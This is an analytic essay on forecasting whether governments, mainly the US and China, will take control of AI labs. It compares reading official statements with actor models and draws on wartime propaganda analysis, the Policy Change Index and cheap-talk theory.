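# Forecasting how governments will respond to transformative AI: reading official sources compared with modelling governments as actors

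## What are the two ways of forecasting a government's response to AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and the balance of power between states on the scale of an industrial revolution. A government response is a state's decision about AI, such as a law, a spending programme, an export control, the takeover of a company or an agreement with another state. People who forecast these decisions mostly use one of two methods. Some read what a government has said and planned, and judge how far to believe it. Others write down what a government of that kind wants and can do, and deduce what it will choose.

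Transformative AI is hard to make forecasts about because nobody can say exactly when it has arrived. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney rejected several published definitions of advanced AI as too vague. They asked instead about a system that speeds up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold. In principle, one could test for this by having some teams work for ten weeks without recent AI and others for one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind. It is easier to tell when a government has made a decision, since decisions usually have dates.

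One such decision is whether a given government will take control of its leading AI developers within three years. Asked in December 2026, that question covers the period to the end of 2029, and people already forecast or bet on versions of it. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the 82 people who had answered *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) by November 2025 put the chance at 20% for the period before 2029. On Kalshi, an exchange where traders stake money on events, the price for "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030 was 37% in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, and about 40% in June, according to Octagon AI. Kalshi's question covers an extra year, so its higher figure doesn't necessarily reflect a change of opinion.

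Anderson-Samways and Delaney define "control" strictly. The government must decide whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and it must acquire the finished model so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit. A president who could halt a company's training run but never received the model would not have control, nor would a state that was legally entitled to a copy but had no say over the training. A minority shareholding would presumably meet neither condition.

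### How a reader of official sources would answer

An official source is a text that a government issues, or that others issue on its behalf, such as a leader's speech, a plan, a decree, a budget or an editorial in a state newspaper. For the United States, a reader would probably start with the statements of President Donald Trump, who would take the decision. On 28 September 2026 two journalists asked him whether he would nationalise the leading AI labs, and he said no, as Stan reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). When they asked why the government did not take shares in the labs, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might." He had already floated a "partnership" to reporters in June, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). By the start of December officials were discussing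 a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but had made no formal approach, according to The Capitalist's *Trump's plan for the US to take a stake in Nvidia*.

The more formal texts fit this picture. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the executive order of June 2026 rejects licensing for the most capable models and sets up a voluntary 30-day channel for developers to give federal agencies access before release. The accord that Trump signed with AI companies in late September relies on self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies are to create internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. A reader would conclude that more oversight is very likely, a shareholding quite possible, and a takeover in the strict sense unlikely.

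A careful reader would also look at what the administration does, because Trump's statements change. In September he warned that regulators "can put you out of business", according to a transcript published by TIME (2026). By 9 November he was saying that he did not mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on legislation, in an interview that Arab 48 summarised in *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). His administration's actions are also hard to reconcile with friendly self-regulation. Axios (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department had imposed sweeping export controls on the AI developer Anthropic and that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, treatment that Washington normally reserves for foreign adversaries. These actions show that officials are willing to coerce a domestic company, whatever the president thinks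 about ownership.

The Cairo Review applies the same method to China and expects "state steering" rather than seizure, based on official phrases and laws. The "two unwavering principles" commit the Party to supporting both the public and the private economy, and the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirms the commitment to the private economy. "AI Plus" is a programme for spreading AI across industry, services and government. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for state purchases of computing services, evaluation of models and national monitoring. These plans imply that the state expects to work through private firms for some time.

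### How a modeller would answer

A stylised actor model represents a government as having a few goals and a few options, and the forecaster deduces its behaviour from these. A modeller of the United States might give it the goals of staying ahead of China and keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals and enemies. Its options range from leaving the AI labs alone, through regulating them and holding shares in them, to taking them over. The modeller then asks which option best serves the goals as AI grows more powerful.

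*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government will come to control AI labs, reasons this way, arguing that rising capability raises national security concerns, which push the government to take control step by step. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which is closer to advocacy than to forecasting, starts from the same stakes. It argues that if superintelligence would give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage, and if Chinese spies have already penetrated the American labs, then the state must act. On this view, Trump's "no" is weak evidence of what the government will do, because he said it before the event that would change his mind.

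Modellers need not predict a dramatic government seizure of the AI labs. *Soft Nationalization* dismisses comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as unrealistic. In a reply to a reader, one of its authors distinguishes control of AI from ownership of the labs. The model produces a conditional forecast of how far the state will go if AI reaches a given level of danger. The Cairo Review provides conditions that could be used in such a forecast for Washington: a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the labs, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

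For the United States, the two forecasters agree on the direction of the government's response but disagree about how likely the extreme outcome is. The forecaster who reads official sources gives it a low probability, based on what one president and his officials have said and signed. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his word will not bind his successor during the last eleven months of the forecast period. The forecaster who models the government as an actor avoids this problem but cannot derive a date from the government's goals. The prediction that the state will step in once AI is dangerous enough is compatible with a takeover in 2028 or in 2040.

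The two methods can disagree more sharply about China. A crude model, in which the state can compel any company and regards AI as vital to its security, predicts that Beijing will seize what it needs. The Cairo Review calls the belief that Beijing could nationalise its labs overnight "both partly true and mostly misleading". Beijing can already direct the labs through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it would gain little from seizing them and might lose the engineers who make them valuable.

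### Three kinds of actor model

The models come in three kinds, which differ in whom they include and in how much calculation they require.

A *bargaining model* predicts a policy from the actors' positions, influence and salience (how much each cares about the issue compared with its other concerns). For the takeover question, the forecaster could place the White House, the Pentagon, Congress, the labs and the cloud companies on a scale from 0 (no state involvement) to 100 (full state ownership), then calculate the position that would result from their influence on one another. This suits cases in which the government is several parties, which a model with a single player called "the United States" can't represent. When Washington restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in mid-2026, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the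 decision among themselves, according to The Cairo Review.

A *race game* is a game-theoretic model in which rival states choose between speed and restraint in developing AI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) builds a series of these models with two players, the United States and China. The simplest is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Root's version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. He then adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the outcome worse. Repetition often helps cooperation in textbook games, so its effect here depends on the details of the model. Cooperation becomes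 a possible outcome only when he adds risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

To get from sabotage between states to a government takeover at home, the modeller must also assume that a government in such a race would trust itself more than a private company to move fast and keep secrets. That assumption is open to doubt. Four of the eleven people in a forecasting workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran thought the US government would prefer a supporting role, for reasons such as pro-market principles and its own lack of expertise.

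An *archetype* is a type, such as cautious regulator or racing power, that a forecaster assigns to a government and uses to predict its behaviour. Archetypes are popular because they require no arithmetic, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on the label. For example, a forecaster who predicts that China will seize its AI labs overnight because it is an authoritarian state has not considered how Beijing would weigh what it would lose.

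### Where the methods overlap

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists theory, abstract models and wargames, and historical cases as separate sources of lessons. In practice, forecasters separate them less. A race game needs payoffs, so somebody has to decide whether the US government values leading more than, say, cheap electricity. They usually base that decision on what its leaders say. Trump told TIME, "We're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning," and a modeller who gives the American player a strong preference for first place is in effect copying that statement into the model.

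Reading official sources also depends on modelling the government. A reader who discounts Trump's denial of a takeover needs some reason to think he would deny it whether or not one was coming, and that reason will be a view about what he wants. The reading of Chinese documents above relies on a small model too. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese plans emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, and infers that Beijing knows it cannot run frontier AI by command. The inference works only if Beijing wants good AI more than it wants obedient companies. In practice, the two methods differ in whether the forecaster relies on official statements or on incentives when they conflict.

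Participants in the workshop used both methods. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first research-accelerating system, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. Three participants cited the pressure of competition with China, a reason that comes from modelling the government as an actor. One cited an official source, a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. The average estimate was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the specialists. Discussion hardly changed the estimates, and the opening ones accounted for about 90% of the variation in the final ones. Participants gave only 4% to nationalisation and 3% to legal compulsion, but those figures can't be used for the three-year question because they cover only a takeover before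 or during the building of one particular system. Two participants thought the government more likely to seize a company after a training run had succeeded.

### Base rates and the Brier score

Both kinds of forecaster can start from a *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened before. *Will the US government control the first AGI* counts 7.7 of 27.5 important technologies as developed under sole or joint US government control, which gives 28%. (The decimals come from projects with shared or changing control.) The study warns against using this figure alone, and the rate depends on which technologies are counted as similar to AI. When Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted 35 American innovations into classes, the government had led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies and 78% of megaprojects. AI could belong in any of these classes. Most of the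 government-led cases were consortia and contracts, and one workshop participant observed that the data contained no nationalisations. The 28% is therefore a base rate for state-led invention, and the rate for takeovers must be much lower.

The *Brier score* measures how accurate a probability forecast was once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a reader gives a takeover a 5% chance, a second person repeats the 28% base rate, and a modeller says 40%. The 5% and 40% are invented for this example.

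| Forecaster | Probability | Score if no takeover | Score if takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Base rate only | 0.28 | 0.0784 | 0.5184 |
| Modeller | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |

The forecaster who reads official sources scores slightly better than the one who models the government if no takeover happens, and much worse if one does. Over many similar questions with the same two forecasts, the reader of official sources would have the better average score as long as the event occurred in fewer than 22.5% of cases. A single outcome proves little, because an event correctly given a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty.

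### Judging forecasts that carry no probability

Most past claims about AI policy don't include a number, so they can only be scored as right, wrong or unclear. To be scored, the text or model must predate the outcome and imply something specific enough to turn out false. The date requirement applies to both methods because governments publish plans for things they have already decided to do, and a modeller who knows the result can always find goals that fit it.

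Some of the claims above would do better under this rule than others. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report two well-known predictions that are not yet due. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, but "some form" is so vague that it will be hard to judge whether he was right. Kokotajlo and colleagues made a more checkable prediction in 2025, that by 2027 the US government would share in key training and deployment decisions at the leading American developer. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that control will grow progressively, but it gives no date or threshold, so almost any new rule would count as confirmation. Official statements vary just as much in how easily they can be checked. Trump's "I might" is compatible with any outcome, but the accord gives the companies a deadline of 31 January 2027, and people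 can check whether they meet it.

A preliminary search found no study in which readers of official sources and modellers of governments forecast the same AI policy decisions in advance from the same information, though it may have missed one. For now, the evidence on accuracy has to come from related kinds of decisions, including the moves that wartime analysts inferred from enemy propaganda, and from AI forecasts whose target dates have passed.

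## How do analysts infer a government's next move from its own words?

During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission listened to German radio and tried to infer what the Nazi leaders would do next. Harold Graves, who helped to organise the unit, recalled having no idea how to begin until someone suggested that scientific analysts ought to classify and count. The unit later became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), whose internal memo *Research on Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988) reports that the analysts soon found they could spot patterns without the counting.

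After the war one of the analysts, Alexander George, compared his and his colleagues' inferences with captured German documents, particularly the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. He published his findings in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) and in a book, *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). His work is useful here because the analysts had made their inferences before they could read the diaries.

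### Reasoning backwards from a broadcast

Early analysts hoped to predict actions from themes that always preceded them, such as a theme that German radio always raised before an attack. This is the direct method, and there was some reason to think it would work. Hans Fritzsche, a leading German propagandist, later told the Nuremberg tribunal how the regime had used propaganda to prepare for some of its aggressions. George also reports a change in the tone and content of German broadcasts to Brazil. In May 1942 Hitler authorised a strong U-boat attack in Brazilian waters, and on 15 August submarines torpedoed five Brazilian ships. The broadcasts may have been part of the plan, but George could not verify the connection directly.

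The direct method can mislead because one theme can serve several purposes. A regime that complains of enemy atrocities might be preparing a reprisal, or it might be distracting people from a defeat. So the analysts came to rely on what George calls the indirect method, which treats a broadcast as the last link in a chain. The leaders' situation affects what they believe and expect, and they choose a policy on that basis. The policy gives the propagandists a goal, and they pick techniques and words to suit it. The analyst starts from the words and works back up the chain.

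One of George's cases, about captured Allied airmen in 1943, can illustrate the steps:

1. *Compare the content with earlier output.* German newspapers mentioned the harsh language that Japan was using about captured airmen, but did not suggest that Germany should treat its own prisoners that way.
2. *Infer the propaganda goal.* Goebbels apparently did not want Germans to expect similar reprisals.
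3. *Infer what would give him that goal.* The simplest explanation is that Hitler had no plan to execute airmen.
4. *Change one part of the explanation and see whether the words still fit.* If Hitler had been planning executions, Goebbels would have had reason to get the public used to the idea, and his restraint would be hard to explain.

Goebbels's diary for 10 May 1943 supports the inference. He wrote that Hitler did not intend to follow the Japanese example and that the press must not suggest otherwise.

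The inference depends mostly on the fourth step, which George compares to the way historians explain events by imagining that one cause had been different and asking what would have followed. This step also requires a theory of when leaders talk about their actions in advance. George lists actions that would shock a government's own people, such as an unpopular declaration of war or the trial of senior officials, and others they would welcome, such as a victory or larger food rations. A government has reason to prepare people for the shocks but can announce good news when it arrives. He treats actions that leaders doubt will succeed as a further case, presumably because promising them would be risky.

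George borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase "the logic of the situation" for this reasoning. It relies on a small actor model, as does The Cairo Review's reading of Chinese plans, but the propaganda analyst's model has to account for particular words on a particular day, so its errors can show up quickly.

The method could outperform other intelligence. In late May 1943 General Eisenhower's chief of staff brought back from Washington an appraisal that Germany was about to attack in Russia on a "monstrous" scale. The propaganda analysts had inferred that no such offensive was coming. In his March orders Hitler had called only for taking the initiative in certain sectors, and in his diary entry for 7 May Goebbels mentioned a "limited offensive" towards Kursk. George counts this in the analysts' favour, because no German offensive in 1943 matched those of the previous two summers. But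 Kursk became one of the largest battles of the war, and a less sympathetic judge might have called the inference half right.

### The V-weapon and the North African landings

British analysts had the best-known success. In 1943 German propaganda was promising the German public retaliation against Britain, and the Allies needed to know whether the promises were based on a new weapon. The British Air Ministry thought some odd installations in northern France were launching sites. But the missiles took so long to appear that some senior Allied officers suspected a hoax to draw bombers away from more important targets.

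*Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, CIA's review of the book, explains that the British analysts made two assumptions about Goebbels. The first was that he would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power, because a false promise would cheer them up for a while but they would remember it when nothing happened. The analysts therefore concluded that Germany really did have some kind of new weapon. The second was that he would not promise retaliation too long before it could happen, and they put the limit at three months. If Goebbels made a firm promise on 1 December, he must have expected the weapon to be ready by 1 March. The analysts then used subtle shifts in the propaganda to follow the leaders' changing private view of the weapon's prospects.

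Goebbels's diary partly confirms this. On 10 September 1943 he wrote that Hitler had told him British raids on Peenemünde, where the Germans were developing the weapon, and on the launching sites had delayed preparations by four to eight weeks.

The analysts' inference about timing was weaker than their inference that the weapon existed. On the three-month rule, every promise made in 1943 should have been fulfilled by the end of March 1944, but the first V-1 flying bombs did not hit England until June. The analysts could infer from the rule only what Goebbels expected, and whether he was right depended on engineers and on how accurately the Allies bombed. A confident date in a government's AI plan is likewise evidence about what officials believe, and they can be wrong about their own projects.

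The American analysts did less well on the same problem. The CIA review attributes this at least partly to their working in isolation, unlike the British. Isolation also hurt them in 1942, before the Allied landings in North Africa. Nobody had told them to look for signs that the Nazis were worried about North Africa, so they kept searching the broadcasts for German views on a second front across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Similarly, someone who searches American AI policy documents for hints of a takeover of the labs may pay little attention to export controls.

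According to the review, another limit that George discusses at some length is that a government may choose not to prepare the public with propaganda before a major action. If its leaders value surprise more, analysts may find no sign of the action in its propaganda.

### How good is 81 percent?

George concluded that 81% of the wartime analysts' inferences were accurate, as FBIS reports. The figure deserves some respect, since few kinds of political analysis have ever been checked against the private diary of the person under study. But it isn't a reliable estimate of how often a reader will predict a government's next decision.

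The percentage covers only the inferences that George could score. The documents probably settle some kinds of question more often than others, and any inference too vague to score is left out. Suppose, for illustration, that he could score half of all the inferences. The accuracy of the whole set could then be anywhere from about 40%, if every unscored inference was wrong, to about 90%, if every one was right.

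George had also been one of the analysts. He therefore knew in detail how they reasoned, but he was evaluating his own unit's work, and the Kursk case shows how much room there was for judgement. For the article he selected cases that he could at least partly verify from historical materials, and according to its abstract he was trying to codify methods "which had been successfully applied". Selecting cases this way is sensible for a handbook, but it biases any estimate of the method's success rate upwards.

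The lack of a baseline is more serious. We can't judge whether 81% is impressive without knowing how often a simpler forecaster would have been right, such as one who always predicted that Germany would carry on as before. Most governments do nothing new in a typical week. If a feared action fails to happen nine times out of ten, someone who always says "no" will be right 90% of the time and will never give a useful warning. The analysts may have done far better than that on hard questions, but the 81% figure doesn't show it. It also combines predictions of action with inferences about the leaders' beliefs and the situation they were in. A rate for the predictions of action alone would be much more useful for forecasting whether a government will seize its AI labs.

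There is little evidence comparable to George's study, and in 1988 FBIS knew of no similar study of its wartime work on other countries. The memo claims that its analysts, using propaganda alone, were "frequently more successful" than analysts with access to every kind of intelligence, but it gives no figures, and its author was asking her superiors to support more research of this kind. An earlier American report, CIA's *Inferences Based on Soviet Propaganda* (1951), acknowledges more uncertainty. It describes inferences about what propagandists intend as speculative and says that prediction from propaganda deserves much more investigation. It also claims that propaganda analysis could have predicted the Soviet bloc's break with the Yugoslav leader Tito, but this is very weak evidence because the break had already happened in 1948.

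### Who is speaking, and what happened last time

Hans Speier, who ran the German section of the wartime unit, required his analysts to distinguish official texts by their *level of authority*, which is how closely a text is tied to the people who make the decision. A radio commentator's threat may be his own idea, while a threat in a leader's speech probably reflects a discussion among people who could carry it out.

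Chinese newspapers show how such a ranking works. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) draws on an account by Guoguang Wu, who edited commentaries at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, in the late 1980s. Party leaders chose subjects for editorials, revised drafts and sometimes wrote commentaries themselves. The general secretary, the most powerful person in the country, had to approve the most important editorials. A reader can therefore infer the general secretary's approval from an editorial of that kind, but not from an unsigned article on an inside page.

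An authoritative text does not always express a settled view. In February 1977 the *People's Daily* promised to uphold whatever Chairman Mao had decided. In May 1978 it published an article titled "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which implied that Mao's decisions were no longer binding. Both texts had the Party's authority, but different factions had won the argument over what to print. Someone who read only the first would have badly misjudged the economic reforms that began in December 1978. The ranking is even harder to apply in Washington, where the most authoritative person often speaks without a script. Trump's "I might" about shares in the AI labs came directly from the decision-maker, but no official had drafted or checked it.

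Besides asking who is speaking, the reader has to ask what followed when the government last used similar words. This is *contextual analysis*, a term FBIS takes from Richard Wich's book *Sino-Soviet Crisis Politics*. Wich argued that the meaning of a political message comes from its context as well as its content. Graves had made the same point to Congress in 1944, using the example of a boy who comes home from a fight. When asked who won, the boy complains that his opponent fought unfairly, and his parents know at once that he lost because they have heard such excuses before. A foreign analyst has to learn what a government's words usually mean from files.

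In one of the memo's two Chinese cases, the foreign ministry issued a "serious warning" in 1971 about an alleged intrusion by an American plane into Chinese airspace. By itself, the phrase sounds like a threat to shoot, but the files showed that it was the 496th such warning since 1958 and that no retaliation had followed the previous 495. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn that record into a probability. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen next time as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no retaliation in 495 trials, that gives 1/497, or about 0.2%. The true uncertainty was somewhat greater, since the warnings were hardly independent trials and one change of policy in Beijing could have ended the pattern.

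In December 1978, a check of the files gave the opposite answer. China's warnings to Vietnam contained threatening statements that it had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Two months later, Chinese troops entered Vietnam. The memo says it was "not rash" to expect this, which seems fair.

However, the Vietnamese case is much weaker evidence than the American one, because the precedent is a single war. The memo also does not mention that, if China really had not used those statements since 1962, it fought Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969 and seized the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 without them. The return of the old wording was a good reason for alarm in 1978, but its absence would have been weak evidence that China would not use force.

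Contextual analysis also requires the government to control what its media print. By 1988 Soviet newspapers were printing more varied opinions under the policy of *glasnost*, and FBIS worried that an unusual article might no longer signal anything about policy. This problem is greater in the United States, where officials contradict one another in public and newspapers print what they like. A file of precedents also takes decades to build. China's warnings about airspace had a 13-year record behind them, while most phrases in AI policy are only a few years old.

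### Letting a program read the *People's Daily*

Working through such files by hand is slow, and two analysts may disagree about what they find. Chan and Zhong designed the Policy Change Index to avoid both problems. It detects changes in the Chinese government's priorities without asking anyone to interpret articles. They used the page on which each *People's Daily* article appears as a ready-made label, because the leadership presumably considers the subjects of front-page articles important.

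Their data consist of about 1.9 million articles from May 1946 to March 2019, 11.8% of which ran on the front page. For each quarter, they train a neural network on 80% of the articles from the previous five years to predict whether an article ran on the front page, based on its text and facts such as its length. They then test the network on the remaining 20% and on the new quarter's articles. If the newspaper's priorities have stayed the same, the network should do about equally well on both.

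They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of articles the network assigned to the front page that really appeared there) and recall (the share of real front-page articles that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Simple accuracy would mislead here. A network that never assigned anything to the front page would be right about 88% of the time, but its F1 score would be zero or close to it. The index for quarter *s*, with *T* as the five-year window before it, is the gap between the two scores:

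PCI(*s*) = |F1(*T*) − F1(*s*)|

If the network scores 0.80 on the old articles and 0.60 on the new ones, the index is 0.20, which suggests that the editors have changed their priorities. The index also rises if the network scores unexpectedly well on the new articles, which can happen when one faction wins and the newspaper becomes more consistent.

A spike doesn't show what the new policy will be, so Chan and Zhong read a sample of the articles that the network got wrong. For early 2004, they looked at front-page articles that the network had assigned to the inside pages. These were disproportionately about poverty, social security, and support for rural areas and state firms, which matches the slower, more redistributive policy that the government later adopted.

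They tested the index against a chronology of major events compiled from histories of the Chinese economy. The main cases they discuss came out as follows:

| Policy change | Start | Did the index give advance warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | May 1958 | Yes |
| Cultural Revolution | May 1966 | No |
| Economic reform | December 1978 | Yes |
| Reform hiatus after the Tiananmen protests | June 1989 | No, and it did not register the event at all |
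| Faster market reform | November 1993 | Yes, in early 1993 |
| Slower market reform | October 2005 | Yes, in early 2004 |
| Stimulus package | November 2008 | No |

On this count the index anticipated four of the seven changes, and Chan and Zhong say that it has not raised any major false alarms. Windows of two or ten years produce much the same spikes, which is reassuring. But it is hard to say how useful this record would be to a forecaster. Chan and Zhong set no threshold for a spike and no limit on how long before the event it may occur. The warning for 2005 came about a year and a half early, and if we allow gaps of that length, many spikes will match some event. For the 1993 change, the paper's own chronology shows that the Party had endorsed the slogan of the new reforms in October 1992, several months before the index moved, so anyone who followed the news already knew about the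 reforms.

The historical test also uses some information from after the dates it simulates. The network processes articles using numerical representations of Chinese words, which Chan and Zhong took from a model trained on the *People's Daily* from 1946 to 2017. A test set in 1958 therefore includes information about how people used words decades later. They acknowledge this in a footnote and explain that using only earlier data would have produced worse representations.

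The explanations for the index's misses are sensible. Mao started the Cultural Revolution as a covert operation against his opponents, the stimulus responded to the sudden financial crisis of 2008, and the government did not want to discuss Tiananmen. But excluding such cases leaves out much of what a forecaster of AI policy would want to know. Several events that might push a state to take over its AI labs, such as a foreign breakthrough or a dangerous model, would also be sudden shocks. The index is better suited to campaigns that a government has time to plan and must persuade its officials to support.

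The dated forecasts are more convincing than the historical ones because nobody could adjust the index to fit events that had not yet happened. In the April 2019 version, written during trade talks between the United States and China, Chan and Zhong judged it unlikely that China would credibly commit to the structural changes Washington was demanding, such as shrinking the state sector and abandoning industrial policy. Zhong (2024), in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, recalls that the talks fell through two weeks after the index had indicated this. The forecast was a success, but it is only one case, and many observers also doubted that China would dismantle its economic model. The next January, the two governments signed a limited deal in which China made promises on intellectual property, another of the American demands, though it is debatable whether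 those promises were credible.

To predict when China would crack down on the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020, a related project estimated how close they were to a "Tiananmen-like crackdown", according to the Policy Change Index home page. Beijing instead imposed a national security law and left the suppression to police and courts. A program that measures how close events are to a past crackdown cannot indicate that the government will choose a different method.

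The Policy Change Index is a nearly pure case of reading official sources. In a brief for the Mercatus Center, Chan and Zhong say that their approach is agnostic about the social and economic causes of policy, which they consider too complex to yield specific predictions. Analysts therefore can't use the index to tell why a policy is changing, or whether the government will still want it after circumstances change.

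### Language models as readers of policy

Large language models can analyse the content of text that the Policy Change Index uses only to predict a page number. Most recent work uses them to classify documents rather than to forecast. For example, Mochtak's *Chasing the Authoritarian Spectre* (2025), cited in *Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (2026), is about detecting authoritarian discourse.

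The most relevant study for AI policy, *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), gave models pairs of Chinese policy directives and asked whether the later directive continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier one, or belonged to a different policy domain. The task is hard because governments disguise their reversals. China introduced its Zero-COVID policy as a measure against an epidemic, but when it dropped the policy in 2022 it spoke of economic growth and social stability, so the two texts share few words.

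Experts labelled 1,000 pairs, and Chang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two experts working independently on 119 of the pairs gave the same label 75.6% of the time, but they would have agreed on nearly half by chance, so the kappa was only 0.527. Without special training, the leading commercial models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all scored 0.30 or lower, and the best open model scored 0.337. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A small open model that the researchers trained on the expert labels scored 0.524.

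Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the trained model has reached the human ceiling is too generous, because the model and human scores come from different comparisons. The model's score measures agreement with the original labels, which an expert assigned under a lenient rule about when two directives belong to the same domain. The human score measures agreement between two later experts who used a stricter rule. On whether the directives were related at all, those experts matched the original labels in fewer than half of the pairs. The model therefore reproduces one set of labels about as closely as two other people agreed on a different set. The two later experts also struggled with finer distinctions, choosing the same category for only seven of the 20 pairs that both labelled as continuation, expansion or restriction.

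When the researchers ran the trained model on AI directives from 1980 to 2024, it found a change of direction in 9.7% of national pairs and 1.6% of provincial pairs. This gives some numerical support to Speier's rule about authority, since most provincial documents repeat or carry out what Beijing has decided. A classifier of this kind could also produce the sort of record FBIS kept on file, showing how often a given type of directive was later tightened or withdrawn. It would only classify existing documents, so somebody would still have to turn the record into a forecast and check it.

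For the years under Xi Jinping, the model labelled 1,147 pairs as expansions and 86 as restrictions. Chang and colleagues take such figures to show that Chinese AI policy has not been the steady tightening that Western media often portray. But their definition of expansion includes adding obligations and making rules more stringent, while restriction includes relaxing them. A directive that imposed stricter controls on AI companies would count as an expansion, and so would one that gave them more money. An analyst would have to read the directives to find out which kind was more common.

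## How often do governments do what they announce?

AI policy is too new for forecasters to have a file of precedents like the one FBIS kept, so they need a more general way to judge which announcements to believe. Economists and political scientists have studied this with small mathematical models, and other researchers have counted how many promises governments keep.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

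*Cheap talk* is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it proves false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender who knows something the receiver does not makes a statement, and the receiver responds with an action that affects them both. The sender is tempted to lie only because the two want somewhat different actions.

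A textbook version of the model fits AI regulation quite well. Suppose a government knows how strict its AI rules will be, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 1 (very strict rules). AI companies consider every point on the scale equally likely and want to prepare for exactly the rules they will get. The government would like them to prepare for rules 0.1 stricter than the real ones. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the companies do and what that side wanted.

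The government can't credibly announce an exact figure. If the companies believed exact figures, a government that planned 0.5 would announce 0.6, and the companies would have no reason to go on believing it. But it can still send a vaguer message, such as "light" or "strict". Let *t* be the dividing line between the two. Companies that hear "light" prepare for the middle of the lower range, *t*/2, and companies that hear "strict" prepare for the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. A government exactly on the line must not care which message it sends, or the line would move. This happens when the preparation it wants, *t* + 0.1, lies halfway between the two responses:

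*t* + 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2]

The solution is *t* = 0.3, so "strict" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. The range is this wide because the companies allow for the government's wish to exaggerate. If the gap between what the two sides want grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero and the companies learn nothing from any statement. If the gap disappears, the government can tell the truth.

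Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in equilibrium always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands. Real people may be more honest than the model's senders, since experiments suggest that many of them dislike lying even when it carries no penalty. It isn't safe to assume that a foreign ministry shares this reluctance.

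A *costly signal* is a statement or act that would harm a speaker who did not mean it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explains how a public threat can become one. In his model of a crisis, each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers *audience costs*, such as the anger of voters, which grow as the public confrontation continues. A bluffer therefore has a reason to give up early, and a leader who keeps escalating is more likely to be serious.

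Political scientists still dispute whether leaders face audience costs, as *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* explains. Sceptics point out that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Autocrats can also face audience costs if other members of the elite are able to act together against them, but this makes their threats more believable only if foreigners can see the danger.

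Both models imply that a statement is evidence only to the extent that an insincere government would have avoided making it. Suppose an insincere government gains *g* from being believed and loses *c* if it is exposed, which happens with probability *q*. It will make the statement whenever *g* is greater than *q* × *c*. The forecaster then needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the event is coming than if it is not.

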